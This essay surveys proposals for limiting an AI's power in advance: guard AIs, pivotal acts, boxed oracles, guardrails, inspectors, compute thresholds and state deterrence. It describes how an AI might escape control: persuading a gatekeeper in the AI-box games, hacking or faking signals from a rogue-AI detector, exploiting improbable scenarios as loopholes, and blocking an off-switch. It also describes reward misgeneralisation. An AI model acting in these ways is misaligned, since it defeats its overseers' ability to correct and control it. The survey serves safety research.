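# Defining limits on an AI's power in advance, and whether an AI can learn them from examples

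## What it means to limit an AI's power in advance

One way to make a powerful AI safe is to give it good values, so that people can accept whatever it does with its power. Another is to restrict its power, so that less depends on its values. Bounded power means that, before putting an AI into use, developers limit how much it may affect the world or which parts of the world it may affect.

Modest limits like this are already common. A bank's payment software can move money only up to a set amount, and a phone app can read only the photographs the phone's owner has chosen to share. The harder proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could learn and work in most of the subjects people can, and superintelligence, which would outdo people in nearly all of them.

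These proposals most often consider an AI whose job is to stop other AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that every increase in an AI's power adds danger, so the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps the next few AGIs from destroying the world. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, a forum post about his views, quotes him calling this the minimality principle. Writers on the subject call a single large action of that sort a pivotal act. A guard AI is an AI that is allowed to prevent dangerous AIs and do nothing else. It might watch for computing centres where someone is training a dangerous system and shut the training down. It would not be allowed to cure diseases or improve governments, even if it could do either well.

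### Ability, permission and effect

In ordinary speech, "power" can mean what an agent is able to do, what it has permission to do, or what it actually changes. A guard AI might be able to break into any data centre on Earth but have permission only to halt certain training runs. In practice, it might only halt one run, or it might also take a hospital offline because the hospital rented servers in the same building.

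A limit on an AI's permissions, abilities or effects does not carry over to the other two. Limits on permissions work only if something makes the AI follow them. Limits on ability are more dependable, since no system can misuse a skill it lacks, but they make the AI less useful, and a guard AI much weaker than the systems it polices would not be very effective. Limits on effects are the hardest to guarantee, because effects depend on the world as well as on the AI.

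An AI's ability is also hard to define, because it depends on the whole system and not just the model, the trained program at its core. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that a model can do more when developers add software that lets it take actions, and less when they monitor its reasoning. A description of what an AI can do therefore has to include which tools and accounts it has.

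Yudkowsky's strawberry task shows how much an AI's ability, its permission and its effect can differ. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cells, though not down to the molecules, without wrecking anything else. He explained why he chose this task in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris, and MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works) published the transcript. Nobody knows how to copy a strawberry like this, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology. Yet the task is plainly physically possible, and it raises no deep moral question. The AI would need enormous ability, but its permission would cover only one plate, and its effect, if all goes well, would be two strawberries on that plate.

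Yudkowsky points out that an AI with the goal of putting strawberries on a plate could make success more certain by building further superintelligences to help, preventing anyone from shutting it down, or putting giant fortresses around the strawberries. The goal alone doesn't rule out any of these actions. He guesses, without offering any measurement, that this one small task contains 90%, if not 99%, of the whole problem of alignment, which is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend. A narrow job may be easier to define than human values, but getting an AI to do it as intended may still be very hard.

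### Amount, domain and the sealed computer

A limit can apply to how much an AI changes, regardless of what it changes. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for a general definition of low impact that would stop even a powerful AI with a simple goal from altering the world extensively. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post from September 2015, proposes limiting the AI's computing instead. The AI would get a task with a definite end, such as planning how to collect 10,080 paperclips, and be scored on how little computing it needs to reach a plan with a 90% chance of working. A system scored this way has no reason to make itself more intelligent than the task requires. Commenters asked why plans that take little computing should be safe, and the author answered that a weaker intelligence could have come up with the same plans. This is only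 partly reassuring, since people of ordinary intelligence often come up with harmful plans.

A domain limit instead restricts which subjects, tools, places or capabilities an AI may have, and allows it to have large effects within the permitted area. One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells, but doesn't understand enough human psychology to manipulate people or enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. Such an assistant could transform medicine, which a strict limit on amount would forbid. The guard AI seems to need both sorts of limit. If it were only restricted to dealing with dangerous AIs, it could still switch off a continent's electricity to halt one training run. A limit on the size of its actions would prevent that, but on its own would still let the AI meddle in small ways in matters unrelated to dangerous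 AIs.

Domain limits are hard to impose on an AGI, according to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, because particular skills tend to come from general ones. An AGI would not have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody could simply build the car module strong and the plane module weak.

A different approach is to confine the AI to a sealed computer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers an AI that has no physical manipulators and can only exchange text with people. Its keepers could bury it in a concrete bunker, inside a cage that blocks radio signals, and limit its vocabulary to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The weak point is the person reading the answers, whom the AI might persuade to release it. Yudkowsky once played such an AI in text conversations with volunteers who played the gatekeeper,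 and according to the paper he persuaded them to let him out in three games of five. This is weak evidence, because there were only five games, a human played the AI and the conversations were kept secret, but it does count against the idea that physical confinement is enough.

Confinement restricts the channels through which an AI can act, but doesn't determine what it would do with wider ones. Bounded power is meant to hold while the AI is connected to the world. The guard AI needs that connection, or at least people who act for it, because it cannot shut down anyone's training run in complete isolation. Developers can use both approaches, and the Oxford paper recommends combining precautions. It also predicts that work on the AI's motivations will bring greater gains, because people already have a fair idea of how to confine an AI securely.

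### From question-answering machines to Bounded AI

The paper calls its confined question-answerer an oracle, and much of the later work on bounded power starts from the same hope that an AI that does less is safer. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called Tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, much as a mapping program suggests a route, and a human decides whether to act on it. Mateusz, who recounts the episode, groups the objections into three. First, agents that act on their own are more useful than tools, so people would be tempted to break a rule to build only tools. Second, the word "tool" is vague enough that people could follow the rule literally while ignoring its purpose. Third, acting on the world helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough system would have an incentive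 to turn itself into an agent.

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) drops passivity and describes an AGI that acts, but only on short-term goals that its users identify for it. Its sample problem is to get an AI to paint all cars pink without turning everything it could ever reach into pink-painted cars. Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* described AI as a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. In 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark returned to Tool AI, arguing for going full speed ahead with every AI tool that meets national safety standards. The Bounded AI proposal of 2025 allows systems to have large effects only inside a chosen domain.

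These proposals have generally let the AI do more over time. An oracle's limits needed little definition because it was isolated except for a text channel. Once an AI acts for itself, isolation no longer constrains it, so the constraint has to come from how the limit is worded.

### Why a limit looks easier to define than human values

The Oxford paper on oracles argues that a safe oracle is easier to achieve than a safe general AI because it takes less to describe. It borrows the idea of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an AI that acts freely to have their own values, and any of those sets of values would take a long description. An AI that stays in its box and answers accurately needs a much shorter one. By this measure, a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude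 easier, though the paper adds that readers need not take the arithmetic too literally.

A rule that is short when written for a human can be long when written for a machine. The same paper later tries to define what "the AI" refers to in a rule. The definition has to cover the physical machine, copies of its code, slightly modified copies, other code that behaves in the same way, and groups of programs that together do what the original would have done. Space, time and causation need definitions as well. Limits are still probably simpler to specify than the whole of human values, since anyone who wanted to write down those values would need most of these definitions too.

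Other writers argue for the smaller target for different reasons. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects the standard of an AI that people would happily give almost any amount of power. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends the goal of following a person's instructions, partly because nobody then has to specify human values precisely. *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics* says more bluntly that if a strawberry-copying machine is safe only when its developers have a complete theory of ethics, they have made a catastrophic design mistake and should start again. Even a modest limit has to include some knowledge of human values, because whether a side effect counts as large depends partly on what people care about.

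A smaller target is also easier to agree on. All the groups in the oracle paper's list would want the same thing from an oracle, even if they dislike one another. I doubt they would agree as completely on a guard AI, because it stops somebody's project, and the project's owner will deny that it was dangerous. Still, people who disagree about what a good life is can agree that they don't want an AI to kill them, and they would find less common ground on a full account of human values.

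Today's cases also sort fairly cleanly. A guard AI is doing its job if it halts a training run that its operators have identified as dangerous, but not if it buys a newspaper or rewrites an election law. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this problem for years, discusses a similar case in episode 18 (2022) of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear. The most bitter disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear, and the whole concept would be harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. Cases sort cleanly today partly because of which ones happen to exist, and a powerful AI could create new ones.

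Finally, some parts of a limit can be numbers. Operators can count the accounts an AI holds, list the networks it can reach and meter its computing power, all without a theory of what power is. Computing power has attracted the most interest. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* says that the only known way to make powerful and general AI is through massive computations, which are difficult and expensive, and it proposes legal caps. But computing power is only a proxy for what an AI can do, and better algorithms let a developer do more with the same machines. Under the proposal, an agency could lower the cap to compensate. A guard AI's fixed computing budget would need similar adjustments.

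### How an AI learns a limit

Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. They run examples, called training data, through it. In many cases they also give it a reward, a score for how well it did, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the score. The system ends up with a rule that did well on those examples. In situations unlike the examples, which are called out of distribution, developers have much less reason to expect the rule to match the one they intended.

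Armstrong's example on AXRP is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, trained agents ignored it and ran to the right. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

An increase in an AI's abilities can have the same result. In another of Armstrong's examples, every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad", and an AI's reward depends on the word. As long as the words match the faces, it doesn't matter which the AI goes by. But once the AI can change the text on the pictures it produces, it makes pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written across them.

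Critics of bounded power start from what training leaves undefined. *Concept Extrapolation*, an introduction to a series of posts on the problem, holds that training data are always insufficient. Examples from today's world will never fully define a concept, so an AI must somehow extend it to cases nobody foresaw. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* similarly argues that training only on outward behaviour leaves many details of an AI's goals open. This is a serious problem for the guard AI, because most of the systems it is meant to stop will be newer than anything in its training data.

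## Choosing the job of preventing dangerous AIs, and the power it needs

An AI could help prevent dangerous AIs by checking what one other AI proposes to do, by inspecting computing centres and reporting what it finds, by halting training runs, or by stopping every rival project in the world. These jobs share a purpose but need very different amounts of power. Anyone who wants to limit such an AI has to choose its job first, because the job determines what the AI must know, what it may do, who can authorise it and when its mandate should end.

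### Checking another AI's actions

A guardrail is a system that checks an AI's output before the output can affect anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one from a new kind of system called Scientist AI. Scientist AI would form theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, unlike the agents AI companies are developing, which pursue goals by acting on the world.

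Suppose an AI agent that runs a company's servers proposes to delete some old files, and its operators have told it not to destroy anything valuable. Scientist AI would work out the plausible readings of that rule. "Valuable" might cover only files the company still uses, or it might include records that former customers could need. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion breaks the rule on at least one plausible reading, and block the deletion if the estimate was above a threshold that people had set, such as 1%.

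The chance that an action breaks at least one of several readings of a rule is at least as high as the chance that it breaks any particular one, so adding a reading can make the guardrail stricter but never looser. Checking several readings is a sensible way to treat a vague rule, but with enough readings the guardrail would block nearly everything.

A question about an impossible situation has no single correct answer. The probability of harm in a given situation is the probability of the situation and the harm together, divided by the probability of the situation. If the situation is impossible, both numbers are zero, and the system could give any answer without being wrong. Bengio and colleagues worry that the system's hidden goals could influence which answer it gives, and that a capable agent could use very unlikely scenarios to find loopholes in safety rules. They propose that the guardrail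 reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. The drawback for a guard AI is that a new kind of AI may look extremely improbable until somebody builds it, so the guardrail could reject questions about it.

The guardrail needs extensive knowledge to predict the consequences of whatever the other AI proposes, but it can only approve or block the proposal. The developer who installs it authorises it. Its mandate covers one question at a time, because Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions. This restriction matters because, according to Bengio and colleagues, anyone who fed the system's answers and new observations back into its next question could turn it into an agent.

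A guardrail protects people only from the AIs connected to it, and a group secretly building a dangerous system would not install one. The paper, a research plan for a system that did not yet exist, acknowledges that guardrails may not be enough. Treaties and regulations can reduce but not eliminate the risk of a rogue AI, and defending humanity against one may require a safe superintelligent agent.

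### Inspecting and reporting

An AI inspector would look for dangerous projects instead of waiting to be sent proposals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that rival countries use such inspectors to check each other's computing centres. The inspector would analyse code and commands on the site and issue a short report, or just a verdict on whether the centre was keeping to its declared limits. A human inspector would learn commercial and military secrets and might leak them, but an AI's output could be restricted to the verdict. The paper calls the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

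The inspector must understand AI training well enough to recognise a dangerous project, even if its owners have disguised it. The inspector is allowed to read what the host country shows it and send a verdict. The countries that agreed to inspections authorise it, and its mandate would presumably last as long as their agreement.

Even an AI that only reports has some power. If it wrongly reports that a country is building a dangerous system, a rival may attack the computing centre. Its predictions can also make themselves true. If it predicts that a country is about to rush its project to completion, the country may hear of the prediction and rush because it expects an attack. Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem for any AI that makes predictions. Their remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This stops the AI from choosing among self-fulfilling predictions,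 but people would still have to decide whether to publish its answer.

An inspector also sees only the sites it is allowed to enter. To find secret projects, it would need other evidence, such as records of where advanced chips have gone. The more projects it has to find without their owners' help, the more it becomes a worldwide surveillance system.

### Halting a training run

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which several countries could use together to disable an AI project. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch sketches a larger system he calls an AI immune system. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure. A network of devices would also fire electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics, at any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue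 AI. Critch offers this as a simplified example that needs a lot more detail.

One reader of his post asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers, an intelligence agency, or researchers testing a network's security. He also asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and found a suspected rogue AI in Russia or China. A false alarm could then lead to an attack on another country.

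Another reader argued that anyone who can build such a detector should expect a clever AI to hack it. Computers would have to do most of the monitoring because there is too much activity for people to follow. Their software would be complicated and need frequent updates, which would give an attacker ways to break in. A rogue AI could suppress the alarm, move to machines that the pulses could not reach, or fake the signal confirming that the pulses had fired. The first reader had pointed out that engineers can make computers very hard to hack by giving them fixed programs and few connections. This works for a satellite, but a detector with a fixed program would fall behind as AIs changed.

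An AI that halts runs therefore needs to know everything an inspector knows, as well as where the hardware is and what else depends on it. It may cut off power or stop processors, which is sabotage unless the country that hosts them has agreed. The people who authorised the AI should be able to end its mandate whenever they choose, but the means of switching it off would be an obvious target for a rogue AI.

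### Stopping every rival

Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act goes furthest. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The long time span excludes achievements like curing cancer, which would help many people but leave the danger from AI unchanged. The entry compares AI research to dealing from a pack in which most cards are harmless and the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black ones disastrous. Dealing 1% more slowly would not be pivotal, but changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be. One candidate on Arbital's list is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage.

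*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, proposes such an AI, about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world. It would control a very large number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and offices. After 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. His *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012) also considers a version that would hold back superhuman AI forever.

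Goertzel thinks either one party would install the AI Nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would authorise it together, which would require closer cooperation than they have now. He expects cooperation to become easier as leaders recognise the risks of new technology.

The AI Nanny's job is also wider than prevention. Its goals include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It must also prevent any technology that threatens its ability to pursue its other goals. Read literally, this could include blocking an improved off-switch. Goertzel's protections include a strong inhibition against doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance, and a requirement to stay open-minded about whether it has misunderstood its goals. He admits that it might misunderstand that requirement too.

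Goertzel's case for the AI Nanny depends on it being much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably does good. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. They argued, according to LessWrong's *nanny ai*, that making a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making an AI with good values. Goertzel answers a stronger objection, that the AI Nanny would be harder to build than such a superintelligence. He points out that it would not have to preserve its goals while redesigning itself into something far more intelligent, because its goals would forbid rapid changes to its own intelligence. This would remove one very hard problem, but the builders would still have to get the AI to understand its original goals correctly, and he says there is no perfect solution to that.

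### Why a narrow purpose can need great power

The job of preventing dangerous AIs applies everywhere, even though it sounds as narrow as the strawberry task. To be sure that nobody builds a dangerous AI, an AI with this job would have to find every project that might build one, including the hidden ones, and overcome any owner who resisted. It could fail by missing just one, whereas a medical AI can do a lot of good while leaving many patients untreated.

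In a passage that Critch quotes with approval, Yudkowsky argues that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could carry out while being too weak to be dangerous. He reasons that people who want to stop reckless AI projects have about the same abilities as the people running them. If they already knew how to stop those projects, they could do it now without an AI. They would need an AI only for something they couldn't work out themselves, and an AI that could do that would be too capable for weakness to make it safe.

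This argument is strongest if the owners of the other projects resist. If they agree to stop provided that everyone else does, a fairly weak AI might help by checking that they all keep their word. So the power a guard AI needs depends partly on how many people cooperate with it. Yudkowsky would probably reply that not everyone cooperates, and that a single well-equipped group that refused would bring the problem back.

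Yudkowsky explained why he wanted the least dangerous sufficient act in a September 2021 online conversation with Ngo about how hard it would be to align a powerful AI. He expected that, even in the best case, the period in which only a very small number of groups had AGI would last just three months to two years. During that time, one of them would have to use its AGI to prevent the others from destroying the world. He wanted the "least dangerous, most easily aligned" task that would achieve this, because every additional thing the AI has to do is another thing its builders have to get right.

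His usual example is to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most advanced AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power an adequate act would take. He said he did not plan to do this, and that it would not be the easiest such act to align, because the machines would have to operate in the complicated open world. He also said that no adequate act was a policy that people could respectably propose.

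Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested a gentler task, having the AI make faster progress on alignment than humans could. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and both are useful for escaping control. On this view, the danger of a job depends on the subjects the AI has to think about, so a job that sounds harmless can require dangerous knowledge.

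Ngo doubted that an AI good at science would have to be good at taking over the world. He argued that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, but people train AIs differently. An AI that learned mainly to predict and understand things might become more intelligent than humans but less inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. For example, he said nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones.

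He did allow that if proving one difficult theorem would save the world, a fairly shallow system might find the proof without becoming dangerous. But he did not think alignment research resembled that task. Neither of them had a test that could settle the matter. It affects every version of the guard, because an AI that can recognise a new and dangerous training method may understand enough to use it.

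Arbital describes the opposite extreme, an AI that can only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A separate program checks each proof, and then the proof is thrown away, so the AI's operators learn only that the theorem is provable. The AI then has hardly any opportunity to manipulate anyone, but no one has found an obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable.

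### Whether anyone should plan a pivotal act

Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he objects to getting the whole change from one institution or one AI. If a laboratory were known to be planning to destroy its competitors' chips, they might fear that it would destroy the world by mistake, and hurry to perform a pivotal act of their own first. The plan could therefore make the AI race more dangerous long before anyone had an AI that could carry it out.

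He also thinks such a laboratory would be hard to run. It would need staff willing to damage other people's property and violate national borders. Its chief executive would then have to wonder whether one of them might sneak out with a copy of the AI and use it against the laboratory for some greater good. In 2022 he was glad to report that none of the successful AGI companies seemed to be planning to carry out pivotal acts on their own.

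Critch prefers what he calls a pivotal process, in which many companies and countries each contribute part of the change. For instance, some could design the pulse emitters for the immune system he describes, and others could install them in their own territories. He expects this to be safer because the world would change in stages, and easier because nobody would be threatening to change it alone. He doesn't claim the countries would succeed in coordinating.

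In the first reply to Critch's post, Yudkowsky asks who would operate the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing political leaders who opposed it. He explains that he says "burn all GPUs" to be honest about how frightening any adequate plan would be. Critch's proposal might sound less frightening only because it is vaguer.

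The reply shows that dividing up the work does not reduce the total power it takes, because someone still has to monitor the computers and deal with anyone who refuses. But it does affect who can misuse that power, and Critch has the better case on that point. If ten governments each control the emitters in their own territory, a faulty AI or a corrupt official in one of them cannot switch off all the world's computers. His predictions about frightened competitors are plausible, though he supports them by reasoning about incentives and gives no evidence from actual cases.

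A commenter on Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) objects to the idea itself, saying that the term creates an artificial gap between pivotal actions and all others and encourages people to think up heroic deeds, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. Arbital defends the gap because, without a strict definition, people can call almost any convenient project relevant to AI safety, including a paper on robotic cars and unemployed truck drivers. Both complaints can be fair. A strict definition helps in judging whether a plan would be enough, but it excludes ten modest measures that might be enough together.

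### Whether stopping rivals buys time

Most plans for a pivotal act assume that, once competing AI projects have stopped, people can take as long as they need to design a better AI. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Cederborg (2024) argues that the people in charge may still have reasons to hurry.

His simpler example involves a limited AI that has stopped all competitors. It will permit the launch of a far more powerful AI, one that would reshape the world, if two thirds of voters approve. The supporters of one design have enough votes now, but people with other values make up a growing share of the population. If the supporters study their design for longer, they will lose the power to launch it, so they have a strong incentive to launch it now and risk a flaw that nobody has found.

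In Thomas Cederborg's main example, a limited AI has uploaded humans to computers, and these humans have enhanced their intelligence in successive generations. They have unlimited time and face no outside threat. The newest generation discovers that the enhancement has changed its values. The others can vote to exclude its members as soon as they find out, so the newest generation tries to persuade them to launch an existing AI design immediately. The enhanced humans may be very good at building the AI they have chosen but poor at judging whether they chose well.

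Cederborg uses a version of coherent extrapolated volition to show that serious flaws can stay hidden. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. The version Cederborg cites gave extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for years, even though it was a fairly well-known version.

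The replies were mostly about terminology. The original title said that a pivotal act might not buy much time, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an act must buy ample time to count as pivotal. Another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic improvement in the chances of a good outcome. Cederborg changed the title anyway. A third commenter noted that people may be unable to know in advance whether an act will be pivotal. This makes it hard to justify taking great power by what it will achieve.

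In the comments, Cederborg added a case in which the UN Security Council authorises the limited AI and voters around the world choose what comes next, though they still have to hurry. The AI's designer has restricted it to a few well-defined tasks and forbidden it to discuss the choice. This makes the AI safer, but it also means the AI can't help voters find a flaw in the design they favour.

These scenarios are invented, and Cederborg does not estimate how likely they are, but they show that stopping competitors doesn't guarantee a long pause. They also show that the end of a mandate needs as much thought as its beginning. If a guard AI's protection ends on a fixed date, anyone who expects to lose influence by then has a reason to act first. A guard AI that also decides which AI may come next gives every faction a reason to fight over it.

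### Leaving prevention to states

Governments might prevent dangerous AIs without giving any AI the power to do it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers already can. In their view, a country that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because the project would threaten them whether or not the country could control the AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first.

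They describe the possible responses as a ladder. A country would start with spying, and then might secretly interfere with a training run or cause chips to fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on computing centres or the power plants that supply them, and then physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is large-scale attacks and threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They doubt that a country could protect itself by putting its computers underground, which would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

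They reject three other strategies. The first is to put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, which they do not consider a credible way to protect national security. The second is a voluntary halt, which they think would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and because countries cannot verify that others have stopped. The third is a single national project to build superintelligence first. Satellites would see it, and it would provoke the attack it was meant to make impossible. The same objection applies to pivotal acts. If one country started building an AI to stop all its rivals, those rivals would have strong reason to destroy it before it was finished, even if the builders sincerely promised that it would do nothing else.

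Deterrence leaves the use of force to institutions that already have that power, and no one has to solve alignment first. But countries' judgements are cruder than a guard AI's might be. A country attacks when it believes that a rival's project is an unacceptable risk to itself, whether or not the project is dangerous to everyone. Countries are also likely to make mistakes. According to the paper, the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no faults, which helps to hide sabotage. For the same reason, a country could mistake a disappointing run for an attack and retaliate.

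Terrorists and other small groups may not respond to threats, so the proposal relies on keeping advanced chips and the most capable models away from them. This would get harder if dangerous AIs came to need fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want countries to use the time to agree on inspections and other ways of checking on each other, and an AI could be most useful for this.

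### What the guard AI may do

Governments can already cut off the electricity to a computing centre, but they have much more trouble finding out what is happening inside one without learning its owner's secrets. This is a reason to have a guard AI do the detection and leave enforcement to people. Such an AI would be slower than one that could act by itself, and it would miss projects in places that refused inspection. Officials might also come to approve its requests without checking them, which would in practice give it the power to halt computing runs. Even so, people would have a chance to catch its mistakes before anyone acted on them.

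The guard AI's mandate can then let it examine training runs at computing centres that participating governments have opened to inspection, using only the access they provide. It may judge whether a run is likely to produce a dangerous AI, report its judgement and evidence to officials those governments appoint, and request a halt. The officials decide whether to halt the run, and they control the switches. The guard AI may not halt a run itself, search anywhere else, choose which AIs people should build instead, or try to extend its mandate. The mandate lasts for one year unless the governments renew it, and they can end it at any time.

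## Saying what counts as a dangerous AI

A guard AI that reports training runs likely to produce a dangerous AI needs a definition of "dangerous". The definition has to be usable before the dangerous AI exists, and clear enough that governments that distrust each other can check how the guard AI applied it.

### Harm and intention

Most people would define a dangerous AI by the harm it could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The paper, written at MIRI, is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban. Its definition describes the right thing to fear, but an inspector can't apply it, because the only direct test would be to let the AI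 try to destroy humanity.

The draft avoids this problem with a presumption. If a developer trains an AI without authorisation and breaks the treaty's limits on computing, the other parties assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. A definition based on intention would also miss developers who build a dangerous AI by accident. Scher and colleagues contrast their draft with an existing treaty on laser weapons, which bans weapons specifically designed to blind people but doesn't try to stop anyone from making one accidentally.

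California's 2025 law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the AI giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An AI that did $10 million of damage in each of a thousand separate incidents would not meet this definition. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A guard AI that several governments run together could not use that exclusion, because each government would want the same one for itself.

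*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses a wider definition. An AI is catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm, if it can substantially help to develop an AI that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. This covers an AI that automates AI research, which may be less obviously dangerous than one that can design weapons. But the definition doesn't limit how much modification counts, and enough extra training could make almost any general model more dangerous. Read literally, the definition would probably include the guard AI itself, because the guard AI has to know so much about training.

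### Counting the computing

Training an AI takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and developers can estimate the total beforehand. Several laws and proposals therefore use that total as a proxy for harm. The totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits computing. MIRI's staff would rather limit what AIs can do, but nobody knows what an AI can do until after it is trained, when it may be too late. The amount of computing used roughly tracks an AI's ability, and outsiders can verify it by monitoring the chips.

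The European Union sets its threshold in the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the July 2026 version of the text. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes much higher limits than the draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the treaty's numbers.

| Operations | Source | What happens above this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance |
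| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on any training run |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk |
| 10^25 | Aguirre | Developer registers the run with a US agency |
| 10^26 | California | Developer publishes a report by the time it releases the model |
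| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban on the run until countries agree to lift it |

The limits in the two proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Aguirre's was higher than the computing used for any AI trained by March 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which is above MIRI's limit, though MIRI doesn't think even the most advanced models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. Its staff set the limit low because they don't know how much computing a superintelligence would take, and they call even this limit a gamble.

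The consequences of a mistake also differ, so a threshold that is reasonable for reporting may be a bad one for halting. A developer whose harmless model crosses California's threshold has to do some paperwork, but would lose the whole project if a guard AI halted every run above the same number.

Any threshold also needs rules for what computation to count. A large model can generate the data that trains a small one, so counting only the small model's own training would understate the computation used to produce it. Aguirre would add the large model's training to the small model's total. California's total includes any further training a developer does on an existing model. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit for further training because between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these models are free to download, so a treaty could not stop people from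 using them, but it could stop large modifications.

Even a careful count of training computation misses some sources of ability. Barnett points out that some models do better when they run for longer on a problem, which takes computation after training. Partly for this reason, Aguirre proposes a second cap, of 10^20 operations per second while an AI is running. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many groups of chips, each too small to monitor.

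### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding better methods and data, so the same ability needs smaller and smaller training runs. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train will take 10^25/g after one year and 10^25/g^2 after two.

The table below gives the result after two years for several values of g. The last column shows how long the smaller run would take on 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA AI chip. Sixteen H100s is the largest group of chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and it cost about $500,000 in 2025. The times are scaled from MIRI's figure of 730 days for 10^24 operations.

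| Yearly improvement (g) | Operations needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 7.8 years |
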